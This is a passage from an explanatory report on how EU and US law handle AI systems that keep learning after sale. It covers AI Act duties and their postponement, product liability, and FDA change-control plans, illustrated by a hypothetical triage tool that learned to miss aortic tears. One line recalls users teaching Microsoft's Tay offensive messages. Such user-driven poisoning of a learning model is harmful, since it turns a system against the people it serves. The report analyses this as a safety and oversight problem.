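A feedback log can contain patients' symptoms, a company's code or someone's private conversations. Ojewale and colleagues recommend logging as little personal content as possible, and using hashes or redacted summaries that point to more detailed records with restricted access. But investigators can't tell from a hash what a correction taught the system, only whether the correction has changed. The hospital would therefore need to keep at least some of the original corrections long enough to investigate harms discovered late.

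If the log records which clinician made each correction, managers could also use it to monitor staff, whether to find someone to blame or to compare how fast people work. Clinicians who feared this might stop correcting the tool. The hospital could replace names with codes, let only investigators match codes to names, and record each time someone does.

Keeping a separate version for each user would add much more to the cost. A model with 9 billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Saving a full copy for each of a million users would take 18 petabytes, and the provider would have to do it again after every update. If each user instead had a 50-megabyte adapter on top of a shared model, the full set of adapters would take 50 terabytes. A system that personalises only through memory needs even less storage, since the provider can save the shared version once and log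 which stored facts the system used for each response.

The work of testing is harder to reduce. A provider can't run a full safety evaluation for every user, and outsiders can't test a user's personal version without access to that user's account. The provider could test the shared model with invented user histories, but it might miss a fault that depends on one person's history. Other users couldn't warn that person about the fault, because none of them would have used the same version.

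## What does the law require of systems that keep learning?

A company that sells a learning system has to satisfy regulators even though the software may behave differently a year later. Two European Union laws deal with this directly. The AI Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets rules that a company must meet before and after it sells a system. The Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance.

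The AI Act reserves its strictest duties for high-risk systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring. Emergency patient triage is on the list, so the hypothetical hospital tool that learned to miss aortic tears would be high-risk. Cursor's Tab and Composer normally would not be, because writing code is not a listed purpose. Under the Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

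### Which duties apply now?

Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The reasons given in its preamble are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

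| Duty | Articles | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control feedback loops, keep logs, allow human oversight | 12, 14, 15, 19, 26 | Postponed to 2 December 2027 for listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| Help a company that takes over as provider after changing the system | 25 | Postponed to the same dates |
| Assess the system again after a substantial modification | 43 | Formally in force since 2 August 2026 |
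| Monitor the system after sale and report serious incidents | 72, 73 | Formally in force since 2 August 2026 |

The last two rows have little practical effect so far. Articles 43, 72 and 73 apply to high-risk systems, but the Omnibus also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, the three articles seem to cover no systems.

A triage tool may both fall under a listed use and be a medical device. The Omnibus requires the provider of such a system to follow the assessment procedure for medical devices, but doesn't separately specify which starting date applies. The earlier date probably applies, since the tool's purpose would already make it high-risk.

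Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Act's preamble treats a significant change as equivalent to a substantial modification. That test is hard to apply to an older system that keeps learning, because it depends partly on what the provider planned in its first assessment under the Act, and an older system never had one.

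### Feedback loops, logs and oversight

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its future inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it "as far as possible", and must take measures against any loops that remain.

This rule covers only part of what went wrong with the triage tool. There was a feedback loop, because the tool's ratings affected which of its errors clinicians later corrected. But the tool could have learned its original mistake even if its ratings had never influenced the data.

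Article 15 also requires consistent accuracy throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the level of accuracy in the instructions. That declaration can become out of date as a system learns. Providers must also protect systems against outsiders who tamper with training data, but it is less clear whether this covers an authorised user who gives bad feedback through the ordinary correction button. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness and cybersecurity provisions. The robustness guideline from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a section on systems that continue to learn, which includes plans for dealing with deterioration.

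Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs should help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring after sale. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a system that drifts slowly. If the triage tool began to miss tears in March and the family asked questions the following January, the hospital could already have lawfully deleted the logs of the first wrong ratings, unless another law required it to keep them longer.

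The provider must also keep technical documentation for ten years, including a description of relevant changes to the system. The documentation might show that the developer retrained the tool in March, but the Act doesn't clearly require the developer to keep every version or correction.

Article 14 requires that a system be designed so people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and overrule or stop it. In the triage case, this safeguard for individual patients also produced the data that made the tool worse for later patients.

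The Act addresses this problem mainly by requiring monitoring after sale, which a recital calls "key" to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The deployer must also monitor the system, following the provider's instructions. If the hospital has reason to think the tool has become dangerous, the hospital must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. The Omnibus requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first postponed duties begin.

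When a serious incident occurs, Article 73 generally gives the provider up to 15 days to report it, or 10 if someone has died. If the triage tool counted as a medical device, the developer would report the death mainly under the rules for such devices. Article 73 also says that a provider investigating an incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. The wording doesn't clearly cover the next scheduled retraining, which could change the system just as much.

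### When does learning amount to a substantial modification?

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. After a substantial modification, *Article 43* requires a new one. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial assessment.
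2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

Article 43 adds a rule for systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system "and its performance" do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The article seems to require the provider to describe both how the system will change and how well it will perform afterwards. A provider that merely declares that its tool will learn from corrections has described only how it will change.

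*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the European think tank CERRE, uses the example of a retailer's tool for ranking job applicants. CERRE thinks that using the tool for internal promotions, feeding it performance reviews and adding video analysis would likely be a substantial change. It is less clear whether retraining alone, on the last 12 months of applications, would be substantial, even though it may change how accurate the tool is for different demographic groups. The retailer could also change the tool's risks without retraining it, by adjusting the scoring weights or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist.

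In the triage case, suppose the developer had stated in its documentation that agreement with clinicians would never fall below 40%. Agreement rose to 60%, so the tool stayed within that limit while it learned to miss aortic tears. This change was probably a substantial modification, because it affected the tool's accuracy and the developer had not planned for it in the documentation. Since nobody at the developer had decided to make the change, the duty to assess the tool again would have begun before anyone there knew about it, and only good monitoring could have revealed it.

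CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification.

CERRE also recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules, so that companies aren't discouraged from improving their systems. Its series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that outcome, although CERRE says that its research is independent. The argument still has some merit, because if every monthly retraining required a full new assessment, a developer that found a dangerous fault might take longer to repair it. EU product guidance reduces the work of reassessment by letting companies reuse tests of anything a modification did not affect.

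If another organisation makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider. A hospital that retrains the tool on its own computers could therefore take on the developer's duties. The Omnibus requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, explaining known failures and giving technical access for testing. According to CERRE, however, the Act does not seem to require the new provider to tell the original one about the modification.

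For most listed purposes, providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves. So an employer's hiring tool could change under a plan that only its provider had assessed. A medical device that needs outside certification would face more scrutiny.

### Who pays when a learning product causes harm?

The AI Act is meant to prevent harm, while the new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) deals with compensation for it. According to the law firm Covington (2025), the directive makes manufacturers liable, regardless of fault, for harm from defective products, including AI and other software. The injured person therefore doesn't have to show that anyone was morally to blame.

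Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December. Some earlier summaries give the cut-off as 9 December, because the original text contained an error that the EU later corrected. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from about August, found the following:

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
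|---|---|
| Finished | 3 (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) |
| Draft law prepared | 12 |
| First steps, but no published draft | 7 |
| No known public progress | 5 |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands had bills in parliament and expected to adopt them in the autumn, so more countries may have finished by now.

Under Article 7 of the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't avoid liability simply by saying that the tool learned the dangerous behaviour later. Learning is not automatically a defect, though, since a tool that learned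 to detect more tears would become safer.

Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. This defence doesn't work if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it makes or authorises changes, or is able to supply updates. The triage developer clearly kept control, because it retrained the tool every month. If the hospital made a substantial modification outside the developer's control, it could be liable as a manufacturer.

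A change plan under the AI Act doesn't remove this liability, because a planned change may avoid a new conformity assessment and still make the product defective. Under the directive's preamble, continuous learning can itself substantially modify a product, which then counts as newly placed on the market from the time of the modification. A tool first sold in November 2026 could therefore come under the new liability rules if continuous learning later modified it substantially.

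The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive makes this easier in several ways, including access to evidence and the rebuttable presumptions described in Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. A court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence after a court order;
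- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the harm came from an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use.

Under Article 10(4), courts must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant must first show that the defect or link in question is at least likely. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the difficulty requirement, and Reed Smith notes that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows their wording.

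The family in the triage case could use figures from the hospital's records to show that the change in the tool likely caused the delay. A patient with a tear had a 70% chance of avoiding the wait with the original version and no chance with the retrained one. The family would also need evidence that earlier treatment could have saved the patient.

The developer's records could decide the case. The directive's preamble cites a product's lack of legally required logging functions as a reason to presume a defect. The AI Act's logging duty does not apply to the triage tool until at least December 2027, so the family could not yet use a missing log to support that presumption. The directive's disclosure rule also covers only evidence that the manufacturer still has. It is unclear how courts will treat a developer that lawfully deleted its logs after six months.

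Manufacturers may have a further defence if scientific knowledge could not have revealed the defect while they controlled the product. This defence would probably fail here, because the hospital's final diagnoses could have revealed the fault. Countries can limit or exclude the defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it.

The directive compensates only people, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and certain damage to property and data. If Composer deleted a company's customer database, the company would have to rely on its contract or other law.

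### The American approach: planning changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device usually has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits with its application for the device. The maker can later make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

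The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts. The last column shows what a plan for the triage tool might contain:

| Part | What the maker explains | Triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Which changes it will make, whether they are automatic, and whether they differ between sites | Monthly retraining, with the same version for every hospital |
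| Modification protocol | How it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the new version | Training on confirmed diagnoses, with a minimum detection rate for each dangerous condition |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls the risks | Better overall accuracy, but a risk of missing rare conditions |

An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. This software guides a nurse or other user in taking ultrasound pictures of the heart. In its 2021 action plan for AI medical software, the FDA singled out the device's use of a predetermined change control plan. The rule for this type of device requires a protocol that identifies how large a change must be to significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The protocol must also state how the maker will measure performance after a change and what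 results are acceptable.

Under Caption Guidance's plan, the maker retrains the software and tests each new version before releasing it. The plan doesn't let the software change itself as each nurse uses it. The FDA's general guidance also allows automatic changes and versions that differ between hospitals, but the maker must still describe those changes beforehand and set the tests they must pass. Software that learns in use could fit such a plan if an automatic system tested every new version before it affected patients. Software that changed after each correction without being tested first would be much harder to fit.

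The plan also has to keep the device within its intended use. The triage developer would need a new application if it wanted its tool to recommend drug doses as well, or if it wanted to release a version that had failed the plan's tests.

### Who must act when a system drifts?

Suppose the triage tool starts missing tears six months after release, and the postponed AI Act duties have begun. The three sets of rules divide the work differently:

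| | EU AI Act | EU Product Liability Directive | FDA change plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to look for drift? | The provider, with help from the deployer | Nobody directly, but the manufacturer may have to pay if it misses a defect | The maker, as far as the plan and other device rules require |
| What if the change is within the plan? | No new assessment | The manufacturer can still be liable | No new application |
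| What if it goes beyond the plan? | New assessment if it is a substantial modification | The manufacturer can be liable; a hospital that made the change may be liable instead | New application if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
| What must the hospital do? | Monitor the tool, stop using it if it seems dangerous, and report the danger | Nothing specific to drift | Report deaths linked to the device to the FDA and the maker |

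All three put most of the burden on the system's developer. This makes sense for the triage tool, because the developer controls retraining, but the developer also needs the hospital's diagnoses to discover the fault. The AI Act comes closest to addressing this by requiring the hospital to monitor the tool and inform the developer. But the hospital follows the developer's monitoring instructions, so it may not look for tears unless those instructions tell it to.

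Responsibility is harder to assign when several systems depend on one another. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to sound an alarm afterwards. The first system's provider retrains it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system was built around the old estimates, so its alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed it. Each provider could keep to its own plan while the combination became more dangerous, and the hospital might be the only organisation that could see the whole problem.

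### Can approval in advance cover what users teach?

Approval in advance works well for gradual changes that a developer can measure. The triage developer could test each monthly version on the same confirmed cases and release it only if it detected at least as many dangerous conditions as the original. The developer could also fix faults quickly, without asking a regulator to review each fix.

However, a plan controls only the results that someone thought to measure. Suppose it requires the tool to recognise at least 95% of urgent patients, and the test includes 1,000 of them, 10 of whom have aortic tears. The original version misses 30 patients, none with a tear, so it scores 97%. A retrained version that misses the same 30 and all 10 patients with tears still scores 96% and passes.

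A separate requirement to recognise at least 9 of the 10 tears would catch this version, but the developer would need to know that tears were worth testing separately. With only ten cases, a version that recognised just 70% of tears in general would still pass about 15% of the time. Tests also can't include a condition that no doctor has yet recorded.

Users make this harder because they can teach a system things that neither its maker nor a regulator considered. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay without listing the offensive messages it would learn from Twitter users. A longer list of forbidden messages would have blocked some of them, but users could have invented others.

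A plan can control how users teach a system even when the developer can't predict what they will teach it. For the triage tool, the plan could require the developer to learn only from confirmed diagnoses, limit how much one month's corrections can change the model, and stop automatic releases if the hospital reports a missed emergency. The first requirement would have addressed the cause of the triage failure. The hospital could also examine a random sample of patients marked as able to wait, to find errors that would otherwise never reach the developer.
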